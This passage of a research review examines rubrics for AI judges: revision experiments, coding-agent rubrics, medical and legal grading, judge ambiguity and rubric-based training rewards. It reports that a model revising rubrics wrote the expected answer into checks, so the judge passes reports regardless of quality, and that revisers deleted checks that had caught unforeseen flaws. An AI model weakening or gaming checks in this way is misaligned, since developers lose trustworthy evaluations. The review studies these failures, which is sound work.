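| Opus, number of checks fixed | Removed | 16.7% |
| Sonnet | Rewritten as a closed list | 25.0% |
| Haiku | Answer written into it for some systems | 66.7% |
| Opus, deletions and merges only | Kept | 100% |

In one note, Opus described the deleted check as "the vague completeness check". Sonnet kept a check on completeness but replaced the open question with a list of expected items. For one system, Haiku told the judge to answer yes unless the report omitted one named weakness. Every flaw the rubrics stopped catching was an unforeseen omission. The rubrics still caught the original planted flaws, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no harm.

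Many rubric-writing guides would encourage the same deletion. The guide that Shen and colleagues use treats "the response must be accurate" as too vague, and a reviser that applied the same standard might well remove the coverage check. But when Asgari and colleagues allowed Opus only to delete or merge checks, it kept the coverage check in all twelve systems. Perhaps Opus removed the check in the other runs mainly because it could replace it with a more specific one.

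The same kind of review made the hand-written checks too strict. Opus cut the share of correct reports that the checks passed from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, largely by adding demands for advice on how to fix the problems. Results were similar on human-labelled data. On RAGTruth, a revision based on 48 labelled responses raised the share of faithful responses passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, but one round of review without labels then lowered it to 46.4%.

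An author can't reliably find unforeseen responses by inventing test cases either. Asgari and colleagues tried to repair the overly strict list from Opus this way. A model wrote test reports, gave each a verdict, and revised the checks whenever the judge disagreed. The judge agreed with the model's verdicts on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports in every round, yet the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had included advice in the reports it meant to pass, so none of them tested whether advice was necessary.

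To measure how much each check helped catch flawed reports, Asgari and colleagues calculated its *Shapley value*, its share of a joint result under a rule from game theory. If *m* checks fail a flawed report, each gets 1/*m* of the credit for catching it. The shares are equal because, if someone added the checks to the rubric in random order, each of the *m* would be equally likely to come first and make the report fail. In the payroll system, a report that named the wrong account failed four checks, so each got a quarter of the credit. The report with the unforeseen omission failed only the coverage check, which got full credit.

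A check that fails a correct report gets a share of the blame in the same way. The revisers deleted 186 checks across all the runs. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only two had any blame for failing correct reports.

Credit of this kind can't protect a check that catches a rare flaw. Each system had only one report with an unforeseen omission. When the researchers withheld that report's label to grade it fairly, no evidence remained that the coverage check did anything, so a rule based on credit alone allowed the check to be deleted. Revisions were much safer when the researchers also barred changes to checks that came from people or from labelled examples. With both protections, nine of the ten rubrics that had been getting worse stayed within 5 points of their starting quality.

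Claude models wrote, revised and applied all the rubrics in these experiments, and the security reports were synthetic. The judges' separate answers agreed at least 97% of the time. That level of agreement may not hold for models from other developers, and almost certainly would not hold for judges like the smallest ones Yan and colleagues tested, which could hardly compare a response with a reference answer.

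### Working code written another way

Software allows a larger test of whether rubrics favour the expected route, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, mostly bug reports, from twelve Python projects. Each task comes with the fix the project accepted and tests that a correct fix should pass.

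For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the project's code as it stood before the fix and wrote a rubric, usually of about ten criteria with weights from 1 to 3. It knew how many lines the accepted fix changed but did not see the fix. It was told to write criteria that any correct solution could meet. GPT-5.4 then read 7,291 patches (proposed code changes) from fifteen AI systems and judged whether each patch met each criterion, without running any code. A patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.836, and those that failed averaged 0.513.

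Gerek and colleagues then compared the working patches with the accepted fixes. They replaced variable names and constants with placeholders, so that renaming wouldn't hide a similarity, and split the code into overlapping runs of three symbols. A patch counted as similar if it contained at least half of the accepted fix's runs. By this measure, 38% of the working patches differed from the accepted fixes. These patches averaged 0.777, compared with 0.872 for the similar ones.

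The gap was widest on criteria about which files and functions to change, where the averages were 0.680 and 0.793. Even so, the rubrics rewarded working patches as well as resemblance to the accepted fix. Given one working and one failing patch for the same task, the working patch scored higher about 87% of the time if it resembled the accepted fix and 76% of the time if it didn't, with ties counted as half.

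Gerek and colleagues say that the gap is consistent with overly specific criteria, but they decline to say which criteria are invalid or how much of the gap such criteria cause. In an appendix, they go further and describe the gap as over-specification "made visible". The more cautious reading seems right, because a patch can pass the tests and still miss a legitimate requirement that the tests don't cover, and the judge can also make mistakes. For one task, four patches made only the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

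The fixes were already public, so the researchers also could not tell whether the model that wrote the rubric had inferred the likely fix from the code or memorized it in training. A model that has memorized one solution may base its criteria on that solution, even if it is not given the solution while writing the rubric.

For a task in Django, a web framework, the tests served as an overly narrow answer key. The bug report described a crash when someone entered an enormous year in a date field. Thirteen of the fifteen systems fixed this by returning the text that the field already produced for other invalid dates. The accepted fix returned "0-0-0" instead, and all thirteen patches failed because the tests required that exact string, which the bug report never mentioned. Nine of the thirteen scored 1.0 on the rubric, while the accepted fix scored 0.773 because two of the criteria expected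 the usual text.

A flawed patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, scored 0.943. It added the requested feature but also left a stray line in another part of the code, which stopped the module from loading. The judge could see the line, but the rubric had no criterion for whether the changed files were valid Python. An author can easily think of that criterion after seeing the failure, but it would be harder to think of every such criterion in advance.

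In another Django task, a patch passed the tests but failed a criterion covering a flaw they had missed. The patch was meant to stop a table's default sort order from affecting how a query groups its results, but it also removed the effect of any order the programmer had requested explicitly. It scored 0.083, which is lower than this flaw warrants. Two other criteria required the mechanism used in the accepted fix, and the judge failed the patch on three more that it arguably met.

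### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical educators have argued about a similar problem since at least the 1990s. In an *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, candidates carry out a clinical task at each of several stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner may tick off expected questions and actions on a checklist or give a global rating of the whole performance. The checklist is close to an answer key, while the global rating is like an open criterion applied by a judge who knows the subject.

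In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) studied two psychiatry stations. Examiners' global ratings rose with clinicians' experience, but checklist scores did not.

Experts may lose marks because they work differently. For a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues videotaped 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 qualified family doctors in two 15-minute interviews with standardized patients. They started from the view that experts approach an interview differently from novices and that scoring methods had not traditionally allowed for this. A doctor who recognises a condition early needs less information and may skip questions that a novice works through one by one. If each question earns a mark, the doctor loses marks by skipping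 them.

Global ratings depend on who gives them. Regehr and colleagues found in 1998 that experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and were more valid measures of performance. Filling in a checklist as well did not improve the ratings. This is good evidence for open criteria when an expert applies them, but we can infer little from it about examiners who couldn't do the task themselves.

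In some clinical skills, checklist scores do rise with expertise. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* compared interns, residents (doctors in specialist training) and consultants performing ultrasound scans of the heart. Their median checklist scores were 110, 264 and 307. Perhaps experts and novices follow much the same steps in a scan, so doing it better also means completing more of the checklist. An interview gives experts more freedom to take a shorter route.

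According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors often disagree about which items to include in a checklist and how much weight each deserves, especially for physical examinations, where their training and specialty influence their opinions. A candidate who learned a different routine than the checklist's author did could lose marks for a competent examination.

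Wood and Pugh (2019) questioned how far the result from the two psychiatry stations applies elsewhere. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Just one station showed a rise in global ratings with training but no rise in checklist scores. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Wood and Pugh conclude that examiners should choose between the two according to the purpose of the examination, not because they believe global ratings measure expertise better.

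The study makes it unlikely that checklists generally fail to detect progress during training. However, it included no doctors who had finished training, and experienced doctors are the most likely to skip the steps that a checklist rewards.

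## When does leaving the judgment to the judge work, and how does it fail?

Open criteria depend on a judge who is an expert at the task, as the medical examiners whose global ratings beat checklists were. Open criteria also help most when a task has many good answers and its quality doesn't split into parts that an author could list in advance. Take, for example, a lawyer's letter telling a client which business decisions a pending merger restricts. Two good letters can differ in order and emphasis, and a letter that covers every relevant clause can still be poor advice.

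### Lawyers comparing drafts

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess work of this kind, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes by choosing the better of two drafts. The 30 tasks came from a private collection by Harvey, a legal software company, with rubrics written by legal experts. The rubrics give points for content, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

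Claude Opus 4.6 wrote drafts at three levels of quality. Its prompt set six qualities, including depth of analysis, completeness and the handling of ambiguity, to the same level: "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". This gave the researchers an intended order of quality that didn't depend on either grading method. For each task, a lawyer either scored one draft from each level with the rubric or compared the three drafts in pairs, choosing between the two drafts in each pair.

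| | Comparing drafts | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row and 0 in the second. The difference looks much larger in the second row because that row pools many lawyers. Each pair of levels in each task drew about 17 choices. If 17 people choose independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, their majority is right only about 64% of the time. For someone who relies on a single judge, the first row is the relevant one, and the gap there is 13 points.

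The rubrics mostly failed to separate the drafts, with drafts from different levels earning the same points on about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. When the points differed, the better draft usually had more. Claude had written all the drafts from the same documents, so even the intermediate ones probably contained most of what the rubrics listed. Eight language models also recovered the intended order better by comparing drafts than by scoring them.

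The better drafts were also longer, so length may explain part of the lawyers' preference for them. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues regenerated the worse draft to make it the longer one. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Without that share, the lawyers would have favoured the better draft about 56% of the time, hardly more than with the rubric. This adjustment may be too large, because longer drafts can be better for covering more exceptions, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. Even so, much less of the result can be credited to legal judgment.

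When the lawyers compared drafts, they worked without criteria, but they also had a second draft to judge the first against. People generally find it easier to tell which of two things is better than to score one of them, so a lawyer who scored a single draft without criteria might have done no better than with the rubric. The advantage of comparing was smallest among the most senior lawyers, which is odd if the advantage came from experience that rubrics can't capture.

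*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey, objects that the prompts in JudgmentBench raised or lowered every quality of an answer together. Real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and rubrics are good at recording those differences. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that a judge without criteria can compare drafts that cover similar ground, but weak evidence that it would notice wrong advice. The survey also cites work on American law exams in which a model that could see the rubric while comparing answers with each other did as well as one that used the rubric to score each answer.

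### One score for the whole rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways for a model to score single answers, using four expert-graded benchmarks and five models. The simplest method, which gives the judge the whole rubric in one prompt, reduced the average error most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

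Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results. Presenting it as a list did not consistently help, though Dev and colleagues think it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

These results support letting the judge weigh the criteria together, as the overall verdicts in the RAGTruth test did. They concern how a judge applies a rubric, not what the rubric contains, since a single prompt can include the full answer.

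### The judge's own answer becomes the key

Under a criterion such as "the answer is correct", the judge must either work out the answer or go by how convincing the response looks. The physics judges who had no solution gave full marks to some worthless answers, which suggests that they often went by how convincing the response looked.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, studied how far a judge's ability to answer a question helps it grade other models' answers. Eleven judges answered questions from 21 tasks and separately graded the answers of three weaker models. At first sight the ability helps enormously. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, Gemini 2.0 Flash graded with a score of 90.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 35.3 on the others. (The score is F1, which is high when the judge passes most of the right answers and few of the wrong ones.)

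Much of that gap arises because the weaker models are often right on the same questions as the judge, and judges tend to pass whatever answer they see. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and correctly grading another model's answer to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. Judges apparently make little use of their ability to solve a problem when they grade another model's solution.

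Lin and colleagues tested giving each judge its own earlier answer as the reference answer. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, judges graded better with their own answers as the reference than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning once they could answer more than half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. It is also based on a judge's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which individual verdicts to trust. They warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may fail a correct answer for not matching it.

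The results depend heavily on the judge, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a question has ten options and the judge passes only answers that match its own. A judge that is right 70% of the time passes 70% of right answers. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it passes only about 3% of wrong answers. But models often make the same mistakes. If the judge, when wrong, picks the same option as a wrong answer half the time, it passes 15% of wrong answers. With the same overlap in mistakes, a judge that is right only 30% of the time passes 30% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones.

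A judge that follows this method grades against an answer key it wrote itself. An open criterion then loses the flexibility that was the main reason to use it, and a correct answer reached by an unfamiliar route is safe from being marked wrong only if the judge compares just the final answers.

### Words the judge has to define

Many open criteria require the judge to interpret a word rather than work out an answer. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish words with several meanings from words with unclear boundaries. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" has one meaning, but no particular height at which it begins to apply. "Complete", a common word in rubrics, has both problems. It can mean that a response deals with every part of the question or that it includes every relevant fact, and in either case the rubric's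 author has rarely decided how much is enough.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally decide between them. They accept that a model often has to choose. The danger in grading is that the judge chooses a different reading from the people whose standard it is supposed to apply, and the verdict doesn't show this.

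Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a pattern that would fit this. They gave identical criteria, without examples, to three inexpensive language models and two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The table shows results for Jev and the three language models on five of the seven sets of material that human raters had marked on ordered levels. The figures are weighted kappas, as for the Olympiad proofs with planted errors.

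| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with the human labels | Each human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the labels. On six of the sets, each of the four judges also gave lower marks on average than the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They inferred these possible conventions from the judges' errors, so they call the explanation exploratory.

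Disagreement among the raters probably explains part of the pattern. On the dialogues and the long answers, the judges agreed with the labels more closely than the raters agreed with one another, so nobody could expect the judges to do much better. But random disagreement would not explain why nearly every judge was too strict.

People can use a criterion differently from what its name suggests. In HelpSteer2, raters' marks for "correctness" have a correlation of 0.94 with their marks for overall helpfulness, so a judge that checked only the facts would be applying a different standard. A baseline that predicts a constant level matches 60.0% of the HelpSteer2 labels, while the three language models match between 39.2% and 54.6%.

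### Criteria that pull in different directions

A judge can read every criterion as its author intended and still have to decide how much each one counts. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other briefly recommends one way. Two criteria favour the first response, and two others favour the second for choosing one option and being brief. If the first two criteria carry 0.35 of the weight each and the others 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

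A rubric without weights therefore does not determine a winner here. If a judge picks a winner anyway without stating the trade-off it assumed, Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion."

The researchers first tested whether judges can withhold a verdict when told to. Six open-weight models received only the result on each criterion, so they had no text to misread. The instructions allowed a response to win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the criteria conflicted, the judge had to report that the rubric didn't decide. All six models were correct on every case without a conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, 577 of the choices stayed with the same response. All 577 went to the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions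 banned majority voting.

Models that reason before they answer broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 conflicts. But a model that follows a rule may not notice when one is missing. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the actual responses in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. It never named a winner when it had the rule, but it named one 176 times when the trade-offs were left open, and in 119 of those verdicts it didn't state what it had assumed.

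Declaring weights in advance, like the 5, 3 and 1 that *Rubricon* uses, at least makes the trade-off visible. Pan and colleagues used a large set of human comparisons on four criteria to estimate how often a rule for combining criteria contradicts the rater's overall choice. A rule that decided only when no criteria conflicted contradicted that choice 0.9% of the time. Allowing each criterion between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, and the rule contradicted the rater in 3.9% of those.

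Weights don't help if the judge scores the criteria differently from the people it stands in for. Pan and colleagues showed this using only human ratings. Four people rated each response in a set for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. When the researchers applied the no-conflict rule to a rater's own scores, it contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the other three raters' average scores, the figure was 28.8%. Human raters, too, apparently interpret those three words quite differently, so a judge that agrees with one rater will often disagree with another.

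### Agreement among judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying vague wording reduces disagreement among judges, using five judges from three developers. They split existing rubrics into smaller clauses, found the clauses the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them, with examples where suitable ones existed. As a control, Claude rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

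On *SummEval*, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, rose from 0.577 to 0.646, compared with 0.572 for the control rewrites. Agreement with the experts did not improve. The rank correlation between the judges' average and the experts' was 0.501 with the original rubric, 0.494 with the contested clauses rewritten, and 0.516 with the control, differences small enough to be noise. On HealthBench and a set of dialogue replies, the rewrites had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

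Han and Kim's explanation is that Opus could identify the clauses that divided the judges but not the reading the experts intended. Its choice of reading made the judges agree more with one another, but not necessarily with the experts. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses and a small number of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so a more varied panel might respond differently.

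A panel of judges is therefore a poor check on a standard they all share. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven ordered sets. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. More expensive models from the same three developers did so 94.8% of the time. The human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these cases, so some of the errors may not be errors at all. Even so, anyone who had only the four verdicts would have seen near-perfect agreement and had no reason to doubt them.

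### Verdicts that follow the wording

A judge may also respond more to how a criterion is phrased than to the response it is grading. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, from the text of the rubric criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy on HealthBench criteria was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria containing words such as "fail" and "not" were more likely to receive a negative verdict.

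This alone is not very alarming. Some criteria require things that few responses mention, so even a perfect judge would fail most responses on them. Two further tests are more informative because they changed one thing and kept the rest fixed.

In the first, another model wrote two responses for each of 493 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. Qwen judged both responses correctly in only 37.7% of the pairs, judged both incorrectly in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the remaining 44.4%. About 60% of its verdicts were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

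In the second test, the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the response the same. The verdict changed as it should for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. Qwen usually failed the response under both versions. Some of those double failures may be correct, since a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin".

Each of these criteria was specific to one question, and many of the HealthBench ones state the expected content, so the study provides no direct evidence about open criteria. It does suggest that a weak enough judge can fail to use any kind of criterion. An open criterion gives such a judge even less to look for, so the wording might matter more there, but Bagaria and colleagues did not test this.

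Stronger models make a version of this mistake when a criterion is negative. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a response that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote that the response failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

### Essays

Essays have most of these difficulties, because no fact settles whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4. The ELLIPSE essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study are by people learning English, and the criteria describe five levels of skills such as grammar. In the human labels, 36.3% of the marks are in the top two levels. Neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. The language models matched the human label exactly 14.1%, 15.0% and 29.8% of the time, while a human rater matched the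 average of the others 51.4% of the time.

The description of the top level for grammar may be part of the problem, because it calls for native-like writing. A judge that takes this literally will almost never award that level to a learner, whereas raters who have read hundreds of learners' essays may use it for the best of them. But the Decider had the same descriptions and matched 51.0% of the labels in one of its answer formats, which Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain. The wording alone evidently does not make a judge too strict.

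Only some kinds of added detail make a rubric work better. According to Han and Kim, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples and added context tended to bring model judges closer to human markers on essays and on instruction following, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* also reports that finer scales lower agreement. A sample essay that earned a 4 gives the judge a standard to compare against, while a longer list of qualities such as "good control of grammar" mostly adds more words to interpret.

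Huynh and colleagues also found that judging each criterion separately tended to help, while RAND found that splitting a rubric into criteria made grading worse. The two studies used different tasks, so developers would have to try both methods on their own essays.

The survey reports that ranking essays in pairs worked better than scoring them one at a time. Comparison avoids some of the difficulty of scoring because the judge doesn't need to know where level 4 begins. But its verdicts only rank the essays against each other, so they can't show whether an essay is good enough to pass.

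Only human marks can show where a level begins. If four judges all give an essay a 3, they may share the human raters' standard or they may all be one level too strict, and we can't tell which from their agreement. With a modest number of human-marked essays, a developer could detect a constant shift and correct it.

Human marks can serve this purpose only if they agree reasonably well, and those for the physics essays did not. The ELLIPSE raters agreed much better, but 46.8% of their averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. In its other answer format, the Decider's marks were 0.46 of a level too low if the researchers rounded those averages up, and almost exactly right if they rounded down.

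Rao and Callison-Burch propose two experiments that could show whether the criteria or the models cause the strict marking. The first adds example essays for each level to see whether the judges' marks rise. The second gives the bare criteria to people who haven't been trained as raters. If they also mark too strictly, the criteria leave out something the trained raters knew.

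## Which form makes the better training reward?

Developers use rubric scores to train models as well as to grade them. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, and a judge scores each one with the rubric. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 become about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. It then adjusts the model to make responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

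Only score differences within a group affect training, so a judge that marks every essay one level too low does no harm. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the model learns nothing. This would happen with the three answers to the muscle question, which tied under the answer-key rubric.

Training is a harder test of a rubric than grading is, because it pushes the model toward whatever the rubric rewards. If a criterion wrongly passes one kind of answer, a benchmark misgrades the few responses of that kind. In training, each time the model writes such an answer, the reward makes it more likely to write another, so a rare mistake can become its usual response.

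### The same answer, whole or split into criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. A stronger model turned each question's reference answer into a rubric of about seven or eight criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The criteria state the formula, its result (780 mEq) and the smaller dose that the response must recommend (about 150 mEq), so a judge can apply them by checking whether the response matches.

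Some criteria go beyond the reference answer. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is a single sentence: boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, and one is about how "immulcifiers" (copied from the question, presumably meaning "emulsifiers") affect solubility. A judge would need to know some chemistry to apply that criterion.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench queries and tested it on 1,000 others. In every condition below, the judge gave each response a single score from 1 to 10.

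| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model that saw only the question | 32.0 |
| Rubric by a model that saw the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

The second and fourth rows differ almost only in form, because the judge gets the same reference answer either whole or as a list of criteria. Splitting the answer into criteria gained 4.2 points, although the rubric's author may also have added some knowledge of its own. Even the weakest rubric beat the reference answer, but only by 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues call this significant. Another of their experiments gave 37.2 with what seems to be the same kind of rubric as the fourth row, so gaps of about a point mean little.

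HealthBench grades with lists of criteria, which favours a model trained on such lists. Training with rubrics beat training with a judge that saw only the question by as much as 31% on HealthBench, in relative terms, but by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without rubrics.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, made a similar comparison without any human answers. The model in training writes eight responses to a question, and a frozen copy of the original model merges them into one estimated answer. The frozen copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria from this estimate, and GPT-4o checks each response against them. The reward is the share of criteria met. In a second condition, GPT-4o instead decided whether each response was equivalent to the estimated answer, yes or no. A third used the physicians' rubrics. These are the HealthBench scores,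 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before training | Equivalent to the estimate? | Criteria from the estimate | Physicians' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Both of the middle conditions use the same estimated answer, so again the form is the main difference. Criteria worked better than the equivalence check for all three models, and training with the check left Llama worse than it was before. But two long pieces of health advice are rarely equivalent, so under a strict check most groups probably contained only failures and gave the model nothing to learn from. Gunjal and colleagues' judge could give partial marks for resemblance to the reference answer, and that reward worked much better than one without a reference. Much of the benefit of criteria may therefore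 come from partial credit.

### When the reference answer won on health and lost on instructions

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on a much broader range of questions. A model turned each web document into a question, a reference answer and a question-specific rubric in one pass, producing about 102,000 questions in ten domains. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They tested each version on seven benchmarks, including IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions about length, keywords or format. The last column is calculated from their results.

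| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 | 52.1 |
| General rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 | 52.8 |
| Reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 | 52.2 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 | 52.3 |

Training with the reference answer as the reward gave the best HealthBench score but the worst average. Li and colleagues explain that good health advice often has to contain particular facts and warnings, which a strong reference answer also contains. Instruction following depends on meeting explicit constraints, which similarity to one answer doesn't measure.

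This explains why the reference answer would help little on IFEval, but not why the score fell to 10.54. When Li and colleagues trained the same model to imitate the reference answers, without reinforcement learning, it scored 46.41, so the answers themselves were evidently not the problem. Perhaps the model learned to write in a way that the judge rated as similar to the references but that broke the requested formats.

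IFEval also accounts for nearly all of the difference in the averages. Without it, the four rewards are within a point of each other, and the general rubric is slightly ahead. The evidence for question-specific rubrics in this experiment therefore comes mainly from one benchmark. It isn't obvious why the question-specific rubrics helped on IFEval, since their author was told to check meaning and to avoid matching exact words unless the task was about wording or format.

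On HealthBench, the question-specific rubrics did worse than no rubric, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. One published rubric, for a question about the virus HSV-1, suggests a possible reason. An answer gains 10 points for identifying the virus and loses 10 for omitting a distinction between two amino acids, arginine and lysine. Someone who hadn't read the source document could easily leave that distinction out of a sound answer. A judge comparing the response with the whole reference answer might treat the omission as minor.

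The last two rows differ mostly in form, because the reference answer and the rubric came from the same document and the same author. The general rubric also lacks the author's knowledge of the question, so its strong result is surprising. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite. Their four-criterion general rubric did worse than question-specific ones, which they attribute to its missing what each question required. However, one of the four criteria rewarded concise answers, and HealthBench gives points for each item that a response covers. Li and colleagues' general rubric named qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, which may suit HealthBench better.

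### What the author saw before writing

Other comparisons keep the rubric's form the same and vary whether the model writing it has the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 35.9 with rubrics that o3-mini wrote using the reference answers and 32.4 with rubrics it wrote without them. Changing which model wrote the rubrics made less difference. Without reference answers, the score was 31.9 with Qwen-7B's rubrics, 32.7 with Qwen-72B's, and 34.2, the highest, with GPT-4o's.

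Jayalath and colleagues made the same change to the material given to the rubric's author. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.38 with criteria written from the estimated answer and 0.34 with criteria written from the question alone. The standard errors of 0.01 cover only the choice of test questions, so another training run might give a different gap. The researchers report this comparison for only one model.

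The estimated answer contains no facts from outside the model. The rubric's author gained only from work already done, much as a judge of limited ability gains from seeing 8051 already factored. The method is therefore attractive where nobody has a reference answer, but the rubric can't correct an error that appears in all eight responses.

Physicians' rubrics were not clearly better as rewards, even though physicians know far more medicine than these models and the test was itself graded with physicians' rubrics. Perhaps a small model meets so few of the experts' criteria that its responses to a question often get the same score. If so, a rubric could list the right criteria and still be a poor reward for a model at that stage.

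### Pictures with no ideal answer

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) studied virtual try-on in *When Rubrics Fail*. In this task, a model receives a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment, and produces an image of that person wearing the garment. Fabric can hang and light can fall in many acceptable ways, so the rubric's author has no single correct image to use as a reference answer.

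The researchers trained an image model with four rewards, all from GPT-5-mini:

- an overall quality score;
- a rubric that GPT-5-mini wrote for each pair of pictures and then applied;
- a score for each of five aspects, such as realism and lighting, for which GPT-5-mini counted errors without listing them;
- a score calculated from an explicit list of errors.

GPT-5 then counted the errors in new images, weighted by severity. Lower scores are better.

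| Reward | Garment pictured flat | Garment pictured on a person |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Unlisted errors | 5.31 | 5.20 |
| Listed errors | 6.03 | 5.72 |

Here the same model wrote the rubric and judged the outputs, so the rubric could not give the judge any knowledge it lacked. It could only direct the judge's attention, and it did this less well than the five fixed aspects. Those aspects work like open criteria, because the judge decides what counts as an error. The judge can do this because it sees the original person and garment, just as the judge of the security reports could find omissions by checking the inventory.

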